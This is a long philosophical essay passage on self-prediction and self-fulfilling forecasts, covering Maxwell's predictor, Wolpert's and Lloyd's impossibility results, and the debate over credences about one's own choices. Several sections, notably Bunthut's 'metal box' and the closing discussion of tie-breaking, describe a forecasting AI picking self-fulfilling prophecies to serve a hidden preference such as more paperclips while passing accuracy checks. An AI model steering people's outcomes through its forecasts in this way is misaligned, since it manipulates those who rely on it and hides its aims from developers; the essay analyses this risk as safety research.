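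An ordinary predictor can get into a similar position by guessing its own output and using the guess as data, but no law of physics makes the guess correct. Suppose the newspaper's machine guesses that it will announce 40%. It calculates that this would make the chance of a run 35.5%, so it prints 35.5%. Its guess about itself was wrong, and its forecast is wrong too, because printing 35.5% makes the true chance about 30%.

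## Choosing how the predictor models itself: in full, roughly or not at all

The newspaper's machine had no model of itself on which to base its guess that it would announce 40%. A predictor could try to do better by working out what it will print, and the most thorough way is to simulate itself. Maxwell considered this in his 2019 post, imagining a machine that starts with a rough model of the whole world, finds the parts that matter most to the question, and models those in more detail. If people will act on the forecast, one of those parts is the machine's own next prediction.

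To find that prediction, the machine simulates itself. The simulated machine has to find the same prediction, so it simulates itself too, and so on without end. Maxwell called this a "hall of mirrors". A naive version of the machine would run forever and print nothing, which he thought useless but not necessarily dangerous.

### How far a full simulation can get

A program can contain a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many quines, which are programs that print their own source code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives them from a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. By that theorem, for any computable rule h that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like h(e). If h turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, then e prints its own text.

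According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, a finite system can hold a description of itself and use it to simulate itself if someone outside supplies the description, but it cannot in general obtain that description by inspecting itself. So an operator could include the predictor's source code in its input data without paradox. The regress starts only when the predictor runs that code to find out what it will print.

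A real machine has to stop the regress somewhere. Maxwell suggested a monitor that detects when a model is using a lot of computation without useful results, and replaces it with a cruder one. Suppose there are nine machines in the nested simulation, counting the real one, and the innermost starts from an assumed announcement of 60%. For the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, the innermost machine calculates a failure probability of 46%. The machine simulating it uses 46% as the announcement and calculates 37.6%, and the next one out gets 32.6%. Each step removes two fifths of the remaining distance from 25%, so the real machine announces 25.4%. The true probability of failure after that announcement is 25.2%.

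For this bank, a truncated simulation gives a good forecast even though it starts from a bad guess. The starting guess matters more for the newspaper's bank, which has consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. With enough levels, any starting guess below 60% leads to a forecast of about 10%, and any guess above 60% leads to about 90%. A programmer who picked the starting guess only to stop an endless loop would therefore also decide whether the bank is likely to survive. For the road that jams when the forecast is low, each extra level switches the printed forecast between 10% and 90%.

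Maxwell also asked what would happen if the machine detected that the simulated computation was similar to its own. It could then skip the simulation, write p for both answers, and solve p = 0.1 + 0.6p to get 25%. But this is a search for a consistent forecast, which he had said a plain predictor would not do without extra machinery. A programmer might add this shortcut just to save computing time.

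### Older arguments against self-prediction

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that calculating machines cannot predict themselves. The machines he considered are given all the laws of physics and can do any calculation, but they are part of the physical world they predict. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper saw two obstacles. The first is physical. A predictor that affects another system has to predict itself too, because that system's future depends partly on what the predictor does. The second is logical and comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic.

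Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects such conclusions about determinism but agrees with Popper that a machine cannot fully predict itself. Suppose a computer simulates its own complete state twice as fast as it runs. After 30 seconds, its memory represents its state at 60 seconds. But by 60 seconds it will have worked out its state at 120 seconds, so its memory at 30 seconds must also represent that later state, and the one at 240 seconds, and so on. No finite memory can hold all this unless the computer is idle.

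That is a good argument against predicting a complete state bit by bit, but a forecast is much smaller. Any whole percentage from 0 to 100 fits in seven bits, and the argument does not rule out a computer working out by 30 seconds which seven bits it will print at 60.

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd bases his argument on computing time. He assumes that decisions follow the laws of physics and that a computer can in principle simulate those laws. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever finish. So if deciders have unlimited time, no general method can tell whether a decider will reach a decision. Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that count as answering "no" if they haven't answered after a set number of steps. A program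 can predict all of these by running each decider until its deadline, but Lloyd proves that any program that predicts them all must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

Suppose, to the contrary, that a program F always predicts deciders correctly within their time limit. Then someone can build a decider G that takes the description of any decider, uses F to predict what that decider would answer when given its own description, and gives the opposite answer. If F is fast enough, G also finishes within the time limit. But when G is given its own description, it answers the opposite of what F predicts it will answer, so F cannot always be both correct and on time.

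Lloyd concludes that it is "more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". The proof supports this only for methods that have to work on every decider, and a particular decider may have a shortcut. For example, a machine that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time can predict its result almost as soon as it starts if it also has the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 500,000,500,000. Lloyd allows for such cases. He claims only that some decisions must be unpredictable and that there is no general way to determine beforehand which ones.

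David Wolpert's theorems apply to predictors with any amount of computing power. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) describes a predictor by two functions of the whole history of the universe. One gives its setup, including the question it is considering, and the other gives its yes-or-no answer. The predictor "infers" a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. If the quantity is the predictor's own answer, one of the questions is "Is your answer no?", and both "yes" and "no" are wrong. So no predictor can infer its own answer in this sense.

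Wolpert had earlier proved a related result about two computers in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*. The proof assumes that each computer can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose the first computer is asked whether the second will answer "yes", and the second is asked whether the first will answer "no". If the first answers "yes" and is right, the second also answers "yes", which is wrong because the first did not answer "no". If the first answers "no" and is right, the second also answers "no", which is wrong because the first did answer "no". Two such computers therefore cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other.

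Both theorems hold for infinitely fast computers, and even for a computer whose input already contains the correct value. They also apply to answers given after the event, so they don't depend on the difficulty of knowing something early. Wolpert requires a guaranteed correct answer to every yes-or-no question about the quantity, so a machine fails his test if even one question lacks that guarantee. Such a machine may still correctly predict at 9:05 that it will print "25%" at 9:10.

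### What happens when the result comes back

Ismael thinks Lloyd's argument is "rather peculiar", because speed is irrelevant. If people could simulate their own decisions instantly, they would have the result before deciding and could use it as a reason to decide differently. Solving the halting problem would not change this.

This is a problem only if the rest of the computation can read the result. A predictor could store a simulated result in a part of memory that its forecasting program never reads, so the result could not change the forecast. A predictor that does read the result, and aims at accuracy, will still print the simulated forecast if that forecast would be right. For example, if the bank's predictor reads that it is going to print 25%, it checks the figure, finds that it would be right, and prints it. If it reads that it is going to print 60%, it calculates 46% and prints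 that instead, so the self-prediction fails.

Takács argues that self-prediction is impossible, using the example of Peter, a man whose brain works as mechanically as a computer. Peter has all the relevant facts about his brain, and a computer correctly works out his next decision from them and displays it on a monitor. Reading the monitor changes his brain, so the facts used in the calculation are now out of date. A new calculation can take that reading into account, but reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never have an up-to-date prediction.

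The weak step in the argument is the inference that a changed brain means a changed decision. Peter could read that he will order soup and still order it. Takács replies that Peter can always contradict the prediction, but that doesn't mean he will. Wolpert also rejects an older claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for how learning it would affect them. He calls this "just not true" and points to adaptive control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that adjust as they run.

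Takács also relies on Victor Gijsbers, who argued in 2023 that self-prediction fails for the same reason as the halting problem. Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about whether something will ever happen, with no time limit. Suppose someone simulates a person who never dies, to find out whether that person will ever say "abibliophobia". If the word has not come up after a thousand simulated years, it might still come up later. But the simulation does show what the person says in any given year. The ordinary halting problem therefore does not make it impossible to answer a question about a known time, such as what the machine will print at 9:10. This objection does not affect Lloyd's proof with deadlines, but that proof concerns general methods and does not rule out a predictor foreseeing a particular output.

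### Guessing the output from a rough self-model

Lloyd tells a story that suggests an easier method, which is to predict from habits. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew his habits, so she always knew what he would order without having to simulate his brain.

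A predictor can learn its own habits in the same way, and so make the "good (not perfect) guesses" that Demski mentioned in his reply to Maxwell. Suppose that, while working on the bank question, the predictor has a credence of 0.9 that it will announce 25% and 0.1 that it will announce 60%. Suppose also that the choice between them carries no other news about the bank. The probability of failure is 0.25 after the first announcement and 0.46 after the other, so the predictor's credence in a failure is

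0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.271.

The predictor has taken its own influence into account without being certain of its output. If it prints 27.1%, both of its guesses about its output were wrong, but the forecast is still good because the true probability after that announcement is 26.3%. A rough self-model works well here because this bank responds only mildly to forecasts.

Other events respond more sharply to the forecast. Suppose someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. If the predictor announces less than 50%, the owner switches to paper, and the digital records have a 20% chance of surviving. If it announces 50% or more, the owner pays for secure backups, and the chance is 80%. In symbols, f(p) = 0.2 when p is below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.8 otherwise. The consistent forecasts are 20% and 80%.

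A predictor with no model of itself has no reason to expect that it will announce a number below 50% rather than one of 50% or more. If it treats the two as equally likely, it calculates a 50% chance of survival and announces that. The owner then pays for backups, and the true chance is 80%. A predictor with a very rough self-model, which knows only that it will announce some number below 50%, can calculate that the chance will be exactly 20% and so make a perfect forecast.

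### Bunthut's metal box

Maxwell had considered a rough self-model too. His machine might notice that it had a history of making negative self-fulfilling prophecies, and so predict that it would make more of them. But he thought it would not pick a prophecy because it was self-fulfilling. The commenter Bunthut described how it could. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The machine is the box, though it doesn't need to know that. When the owner asks about the digital records, it reasons as follows:

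1. The records' survival depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting them, and this depends on what the box announces.
2. The box makes self-fulfilling prophecies, so it will announce either 20% or 80%.
3. People who expect to lose their digital records use more paper, and therefore more paperclips. So the box will announce 20%.
4. If the box announces 20%, the records have a 20% chance of surviving. So the correct forecast is 20%.

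The machine prints 20%, and its belief about the box turns out to be true. Bunthut writes that "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple."

The same thing can happen without the paperclips. A predictor that believes "this box gives the lowest consistent forecast" prints 20%, and one that believes "this box gives the highest consistent forecast" prints 80%. Both are right about the records and about themselves, so comparing their forecasts with what happens would not reveal a mistake in either, even though their owners' records have very different prospects.

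The machine applies a simple rule to an object in its model of the world. It doesn't read its output early or simulate itself in detail, so Maxwell's time-travel argument doesn't apply. Working out what the box will do already includes searching for self-fulfilling answers, so the machine needs no special procedure for checking its own forecasts.

Bunthut does not explain where the belief about the box would come from, and a forecasting machine is unlikely to start out believing that it favours paperclips. But a much weaker belief would be enough. Let q be the machine's credence that the box will announce less than 50%. Its estimate of the records' survival is then 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q), or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is below 50% whenever q is above 0.5. A machine that starts with q = 0.6 prints 44%. This is a poor forecast, because the true chance is then 20%, but it confirms that the box gives low numbers.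 If the machine learns from its past outputs, q will rise the next time a similar question comes up, and its forecasts will approach 20%. A machine that starts with q = 0.4 prints 56% and moves towards 80%. A slight initial leaning, perhaps an accidental one, could therefore determine which of the two values the forecasts approach.

As a precaution, Maxwell had suggested asking the machine whether the terrible prophecies would continue if people took a particular action. Bunthut doubted that this would always help, because the machine has to consider the situations in which people would take the action. If they would mostly take it because of something the machine had announced, and the machine announces whatever leads to the most paperclips, the action will probably fail in those situations.

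Bunthut thought it might be safer to ask only questions of the form "Will X happen if I do Y now?", with no time to learn anything new between hearing the answer and acting. The correct answer would then not depend on whether the person did Y. But this would not help when several people act on forecasts from their own machines. Bunthut suspected they could solve that problem only by coordinating.

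### Does training favour a predictor that recognises itself?

Maxwell called his imagined machine a "dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Its model of the world may include a forecasting machine, but it treats that machine like any other object. Maxwell thought a predictor would behave this way by default and would need special code, an "ego", to treat the forecasting machine as itself. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that training would tend to produce the ego without special code.

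Hubinger considered a predictor whose training data contain so much information about it that it has to model itself. If this self-model is separate from the machinery that makes its predictions, the predictor stores the same information twice. A predictor that used the same machinery for both purposes would be simpler. Machine learning favours simple models, so Hubinger expected training to produce the shared version.

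Maxwell replied that the training data are not usually about the predictor, and that having a brain does not teach anyone neuroscience. He compared Hubinger's argument to expecting the compression program zip to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that this confuses the data with the model. Training favours a short description of the model, and the model contains the two copies. He gave the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its programmers chose the general architecture, but training produced everything specific about how it makes predictions.

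Maxwell granted that a model would easily learn to predict its own predictions, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. He compared it to a person who assumes that all staplers work the same way, which saves remembering each one's details, without thinking that they are all the same stapler. He also proposed testing a model by hiding some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and asking it to predict them from the others. He expected it to do terribly. Hubinger thought this was the wrong task, because a model can understand its own predictive process, and therefore its output, without understanding its weights. They did not reach agreement, and neither offered measurements of self-prediction, which researchers have since made with language models.

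Maxwell's stapler example is a good reply on the question of identity, because a predictor can reuse its own machinery without recognising itself. But recognition matters less than either Maxwell or Hubinger suggested, since Bunthut's machine makes self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it is the box. Nor does a predictor with Hubinger's shared machinery automatically know its output early. If it runs its own forecasting process to find out what it will say, that run may have to forecast its own output too, and so on. A model that is short to describe can still take a long time to run, so the predictor needs a rule for stopping or a way to solve for a consistent forecast.

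Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, thought that how a predictor comes to model itself depends on how people train it. If they train it on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its predictions cannot change the outcomes used to score it, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably end up as a dualist. If they let it predict the real future and then adjust it according to what happens, its predictions can affect its own score. Training would then favour versions that correctly account for their own influence, because they would score better. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and was not the design he had in mind. Finnveden answered that developers who had not noticed that forecasts affect events might train a predictor this way while believing they were only fitting it to data.

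## Whether to give an unfinished choice a probability

The predictor with a rough self-model had a credence of 0.9 that it would announce 25%, although it was still working out what to announce. Some philosophers would object that someone who is still deciding what to do cannot, or at least should not, have a credence about the decision. One of them, Isaac Levi, gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". This view goes further than Maxwell, who said only that a predictor cannot know its unfinished forecast. If it holds for machines, a predictor cannot even make an educated guess about that forecast.

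### A weak thesis and a strong one

Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that a person making a choice does not give any of her options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that she does not give them probabilities at all. A diner choosing between red and white wine could have a credence of 0.7 that she will order red under the weak thesis, but not under the strong one.

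Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended the strong thesis but objected to this statement of the weak one. The diner can be certain that she will order one wine or the other, so at least one prediction about her choice has probability one. Levi called this a quibble. His more important objection was that an event with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one, but it could still fail to settle there. Levi therefore left zero and one out of his own weak thesis, which requires every option to remain a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the chooser fully believes rules it out.

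The strong thesis also rules out some credences about things other than the choice itself. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry would have to equal his credence that he will choose Iraq, so the strong thesis forbids both.

The same happens with the bank. The predictor with the rough self-model put the chance of failure at 0.271 overall, against 0.25 after announcing 25% and 0.46 after announcing 60%. From these three numbers, anyone can work back to its credence in the first announcement with a formula that Rabinowicz gives:

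P(it announces 25%) = (0.46 − 0.271) / (0.46 − 0.25) = 0.9.

A predictor with no credence in its output therefore can't have a credence in the bank's failure either. For rain, the two conditional probabilities are equal, so the formula gives 0/0 and the predictor's credence in its output can't be calculated from its credence in rain. The strong thesis therefore implies that a predictor can't have a probability for any event its forecast affects until it has settled on the forecast.

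### What a bet on one's own choice measures

The best-known argument for the strong thesis treats a credence as literally a willingness to bet. Someone who would pay £9 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains should also pay 90p for one that pays £1, because only the ratio of price to prize matters. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this no longer holds when people bet on their own acts.

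Suppose the diner prefers red to white by 50p, and a friend offers her, for £9, a bet that pays £10 if she orders white. If she takes the bet and orders white, she makes £1 and gives up 50p worth of enjoyment, which leaves her 50p better off than ordering red without the bet. So she accepts and orders white. Paying £9 for a similar bet on rain would indicate a credence of at least 0.9 in rain. But she was about to order red before her friend offered the bet, so her acceptance shows only that she would rather have £1 than the better wine.

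The friend could also offer a smaller bet at the same odds, 90p for a prize of £1. Winning would bring her only 10p, so she refuses and orders red. She accepts one bet and refuses the other at identical odds, so she has no betting rate for ordering white. If a credence is a betting rate, she also has no credence that she will order white.

In Levi's version, the bet is on red, the wine the diner prefers. She would pay any price up to £10 for a bet that returns £10 if she orders red, because she can take the bet, order red and at least get her money back. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1, and if that is her credence, she is certain that she will order red. White is then no longer a serious possibility, and by Levi's weak thesis it is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options would ever be available and the rules of rational choice would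 have nothing to exclude. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the diner should have such credences.

Rabinowicz objects that betting on white is not the same as ordering it. The diner might pay her £9 and then order red out of habit. Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will follow through, and such certainty about her own choice conflicts with the weak thesis. Against Levi, Rabinowicz describes a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is happy to change lanes and accelerate. If the motorist has doubts about changing lanes, accelerating is a bad idea. Similarly, "bet on red and order red" can be a good package even if the bet is a bad one on its own. Levi answers that the diner chooses the bet and the wine together, so she can't doubt that she will follow through. He thinks it makes sense to consider the bet "on its own" only for someone who isn't deciding.

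Rabinowicz grants that the offer of a bet can change how likely the diner is to order white, so her response cannot measure the credence she had before the offer. He concludes that credences and betting rates sometimes differ. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the philosopher James Joyce replied to Levi in much the same way. Joyce said the argument shows that such credences are "difficult to measure", which doesn't make them incoherent. Hájek gives an example without deliberation. He is confident every evening that he will fall asleep. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep tonight, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. That wouldn't show that he had no credence about falling asleep before the bet.

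Rabinowicz describes a deal that could in principle measure the diner's credence. She agrees to either buy or sell a bet on red at a stated price, without knowing which her friend will demand. Suppose the bet pays £10 and her credence in red is 0.7. At a price of £7, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At £6, buying is worth £1 to her but selling costs her £1. If she judges a deal by its worst case, she will accept only the £7 price, which reveals her credence of 0.7. She also has no new reason to order red, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party wants.

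The problem in the betting argument is therefore one of measurement, and it can also arise with machines. Suppose a developer rewards a predictor for correctly stating in advance what its forecast will be. If the predictor can earn the reward by changing its forecast to match the statement, a high score does not show that it foresaw the forecast.

### Whether such a probability has any use

Spohn also had a simpler argument, which Levi shares. A chooser compares options by their likely results, and an option doesn't become better or worse because she is likely to take it. Levi concludes that her credences about which option she will take are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Rabinowicz suggests a modest use for these credences. They can save a chooser time by letting her give little thought to unattractive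 options she is unlikely to choose.

These probabilities have a more important use when a choice is evidence about its own consequences. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses a puzzle of this kind by the philosopher Andy Egan. An assassin is aiming at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and holding fire is worth 0. In the assassin's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also tends to give people the nerve to kill. Of those who have it, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't.

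At first the assassin's credence in having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and looks like the better option. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if the assassin becomes certain of shooting, the expected value of shooting falls to −5. Joyce thinks the assassin should keep revising until the credences settle rather than act on the first figure, which leaves out the evidence of the assassin's own inclination to shoot. In one version of the calculation, the credences settle at 0.5 for having the lesion and 0.4 for shooting, where both options have an expected value of zero.

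A predictor's method determines whether it has a use for credences about its own output. To look for a consistent forecast, it needs only the chance of failure after each possible announcement. In a 1929 passage that Liu and Price quote, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that one can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". But the predictor that reached 27.1% by averaging over its two likely announcements needed their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, so Spohn's argument fails for that predictor.

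### Credences under revision

In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Yang Liu and Huw Price defend a version of the thesis that does not depend on bets. They compare a chooser with an old-fashioned airport arrivals board. While the tiles for a flight are flipping, the board shows no arrival time for it. The board showed one a minute ago, but travellers should wait for the new time rather than rely on the old one.

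Their other example is a detective called Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. A constable who now reports that she "is 75% confident" misleads his listeners, because that was her view before lunch and nobody yet knows what she will conclude. Liu and Price say her credence is suspended. They think that deciding is also a kind of updating, so a person's credence about what she will do is suspended while she decides.

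One of Hájek's objections to the strong thesis is that it makes a chooser's credences vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, and that neither change follows the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Liu and Price reply that Marple's credence does the same. Any reasoner that needs time to apply the rule will have a gap in its credences while applying it.

Hájek also points out that people can compare probabilities in the middle of a decision. The diner knows that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two jobs becomes more likely to take one when that employer adds $10,000 to the salary, even though the decision is still open. These judgments seem sensible, and calling the credence suspended does not explain them away. Marple, too, could stop in the garden and estimate how likely she is to come in still suspecting the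 butler.

Liu and Price can accept much of this, because they allow that Marple's old 75% may remain in her memory, marked as under review. They think that whether to call that record a credence is partly a matter of words. But the record still differs in practice from an ordinary credence, because she should not act on it as though she had finished thinking.

Whether a chooser can keep a working estimate of her choice may depend on how she is built. Liu and Price illustrate this with two imaginary creatures that move left or right at random:

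- **Partial Dice Head** has a coin inside it. It moves left on heads and right on tails. While the coin is in the air, the rest of the creature can still think, so if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of 0.5 that it will move left.
- **Total Dice Head** has no coin. It unplugs its own central processor and tosses that, and a small separate part plugs the processor back in afterwards. During the toss it cannot consider evidence about anything, including which way it will move.

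Both creatures choose at random, but only Total Dice Head has a gap in its credences. If deliberating takes up all of a person's attention, people are like Total Dice Head. The gap would then result from how human brains work, and a phone that predicted its owner's order from past meals could fill it.

### Looking through the question

Liu and Price think the gap also has a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks a person whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. Roy Edgley, another philosopher, called this feature of thought transparency, meaning that one answers "Do I believe it?" by asking "Is it so?" It applies only to one's own present beliefs. To find out what she believed yesterday, or what her neighbour believes, she needs evidence about those beliefs.

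Moran extends this to action. A person normally answers "What am I going to do?" by working out what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest could answer the second question with a prediction if it were about tomorrow, but since it is about today, it only repeats the first, and he answers both by deciding.

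A predictor's answer about the bank is separate from whether the bank fails, even though the predictor would normally find out what it will say by working out how likely the bank is to fail. This transparency concerns how one reaches an answer, and it helps explain why it is tempting to merge the answer with the expected observation, as the engineer does. Edgley himself warned that the correct answers to the two questions need not be the same. A person can, for example, believe that it is raining when it is not.

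Sometimes a predictor cannot use one calculation to work out both what will happen and what it will output. The predictor that minimises a squared penalty prints 0% even though it assigns a 10% probability to the bank's failure. To foresee its own output, it has to consider how its developers score it as well as what will happen to the bank.

### Where responsibility comes in

Moran thinks transparency is more than a habit, because a person who treated all her beliefs and decisions as data about herself would never make up her mind, and so would have no beliefs or decisions to collect data on. While she deliberates, she has to settle the question herself instead of looking for evidence about how she will settle it. Her phone can keep predicting her order, but it is not part of the chooser in Moran's sense, because it does not share responsibility for the choice. Liu and Price concede that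 someone who counts the woman and her phone as one extended agent can reject the thesis for that agent.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova uses two cases adapted from Berislav Marušić to show why responsibility might matter. In one, a would-be marathon runner has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In the other, she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance is 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner would be wrong to treat her training as another lottery, because whether she keeps it up depends on her. Vavova's conclusion is milder than Levi's. She holds that the runner may have the 30% credence and should use it in planning, for example by arranging support for the hard weeks, but that it plays a different role for the runner than for the bookmaker.

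The latest contribution, Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), challenges even the weak thesis. Hieronymi argues that people can be certain what they will decide and still have to decide it. Suppose a person completely trusts the judgment of a close friend, who is sure the person will adopt a child. The person now expects to adopt but still has to decide, because they don't yet see the reasons for adopting as decisive. As those reasons become clearer, the friend's prediction looks better and better, and the person has no need to forget it. Hieronymi explains that being certain of an outcome differs from being unable to affect it. The adoption is certain but still depends on the person's decision, whereas a patient with a 30% risk of a genetic illness may be unable to change that risk even though the outcome is uncertain.

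This seems right, and it removes the main reason to think that a chooser must avoid strong evidence about her choice. Such evidence causes trouble only if it changes the decision it is about, and in Hieronymi's example it does not. Daniel Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, takes a middle position that also lets choosers keep their credences. He considers an agent that reasons about itself as it does about anything else in nature. Roughly, such an agent regards something as under its control if its probabilities for the alternatives track how desirable it finds them. Control then appears as a pattern in the agent's credences, so the agent can choose without giving them up.

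### The predictor at 9:05

At 9:05 the bank's predictor is halfway through its computation and will print 25% in five minutes. Its running estimate of the bank's chances is in the same state as the arrivals board, though faster hardware would shorten the time it stays that way. This part of Liu and Price's account assumes only a process that takes time, so it applies to any predictor, whether or not it counts as an agent.

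Whether the predictor has a credence about what it will print before it finishes depends on its design. If a separate module compares the question with past forecasts while the main computation runs, the predictor resembles Partial Dice Head, and at 9:05 it can have a credence of 0.9 that it will print "25%". If the main computation takes up the whole machine, the predictor resembles Total Dice Head and has no such credence until 9:10. A developer can turn the second design into the first by adding such a module.

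The betting argument applies only if a payoff can change the output. Suppose the separate module will pay up to 90p for a ticket worth £1 if the machine prints "25%", and neither the module nor the ticket can influence the forecast. The bet then works like a bet on rain, and the price reveals a credence of 0.9. If the module could alter the forecast to win, it would be in the diner's position. Levi's argument also requires a chooser with several options and rules for excluding some of them. A program that only turns data into a number does not have options in that sense.

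Moran's stronger claim, that a chooser must not treat her own decision as a matter for evidence, applies only to an agent that is responsible for its choice. The runner who consults her record of broken resolutions may be excusing herself in advance. A predictor that consults a log of its past forecasts has made no resolution it could abandon, so the log is simply evidence. Moran's stronger claim therefore hardly applies to Maxwell's plain predictor.

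The newspaper's AI is a harder case, since a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true if printed. If the AI selects among them by comparing what each would do to the bank, it is much more like a chooser, and it is reasonable to ask who is responsible for the selection. Even then, it can estimate from its record which of the three it will print, if part of it is free to do the estimating.

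## Counting the correct answers to a question about the answer

The newspaper's AI has three forecasts that would come true if printed. A machine asked "What will you print?" has as many correct answers as there are words. Other questions about the answer have only one or two correct answers, or none. We can count the correct answers by supposing that the machine gives each possible answer in turn and checking whether it would be right.

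Ismael imagines a would-be oracle that shows its answers on a display. Someone asks it, "Is the answer about to be displayed 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, because displaying "yes" makes the correct answer "no", and displaying "no" makes it "yes". The second question is "Is the answer about to be displayed 'yes'?" Both answers are correct this time, because whichever one the oracle displays is true once displayed. The third question is "What is the answer about to be displayed?", and any answer the oracle displays is correct.

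A question can be about its own answer and still have exactly one correct answer. One example is "How many letters are in the English number word you are about to print?" The only correct answer is "four", because no other English number word has as many letters as the number it names. "Three", for instance, has five letters. The machine's knowledge of spelling determines this answer as firmly as atmospheric data determine a rain forecast.

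### A device that proves predictions wrong

The count is also zero for Ismael's red and green box, which does the opposite of any prediction it receives. A few lines of code can do the same without any randomness, by reading a predicted 0 or 1 and outputting the other digit.

The box differs from the "no" question in that the flash is a separate event, which the prediction causes after a short delay. An operator could therefore cut the wire that carries the prediction to the box. The displayed answer to the "no" question is itself the event being predicted, so there is no connection to cut. In both cases, a predictor can still be right in private. It can tell the box "green" and write "red" in a sealed envelope, or display "yes" and write "no". Only the answer sent to the box or shown on the display cannot be correct.

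The philosopher Michael Scriven described a different version in 1965. His device has the same data as the predictor, so it simulates the predictor's calculation instead of receiving the prediction, then does the opposite of the result. The outcome depends partly on which one calculates faster. In Ismael's version, extra time and computing power don't help the predictor, because it must reveal its answer to the box before the box acts.

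### Decisions as predictions that cannot be false

Ismael models decision-making on the kind of question to which any answer is correct. People do not always do what they decide to do, but someone who asks herself "What will I decide to do here?" cannot answer falsely, because her answer is her decision. Ismael concludes that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Waiting to see what one will decide does not usually work, because there is no decision until one makes it.

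This gives Ismael a reply to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". The statement about the walk expresses an intention, which helps bring about the walk, while the one about being sick is normally just a prediction. Ismael admits that the thought of being sick can make a person sick, and that "I'm going to get old" would be a better example.

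Decisions then serve as data for other predictions. For example, whether a robot crossing a room full of moving objects will be hit depends on its own movements, so it has to predict what would follow from each choice it could make. Some decisions reveal more about the future than others. People who decide to raise a hand almost always do it, but they follow through less reliably on decisions about exercise. Someone who would like to exercise five days a week, but is more likely to keep to a plan of three, should consider that before deciding.

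Ismael describes such answers as free of epistemic constraints, which means that no evidence could make them false. Evidence can still help predict the answer. If a log shows that a machine has printed "blue" a thousand times in reply to "What will you print?", the machine has good reason to expect "blue" again, though "red" would be just as correct.

Ismael adds that when evidence no longer constrains the answer, preferences can guide it. An oracle could pick the answer whose consequences it likes best. Maxwell's plain predictor has no preferences. If it rates every word for accuracy, all the words tie, and something else has to break the tie, such as alphabetical order or a habit left over from training. But a developer who checked only for accuracy would not notice if a preference were breaking the tie.

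### The same count with probabilities

Suppose the machine must print a probability p for some claim. The correct answers are then the consistent forecasts, where f(p) = p.

| What the operator asks about | f(p) | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| "The number you print is at least 0.5" | 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
| "The number you print is below 0.5" | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
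| A lamp that lights with exactly the printed probability | p | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| A box that flashes green with probability 1 − p | 1 − p | 0.5 |

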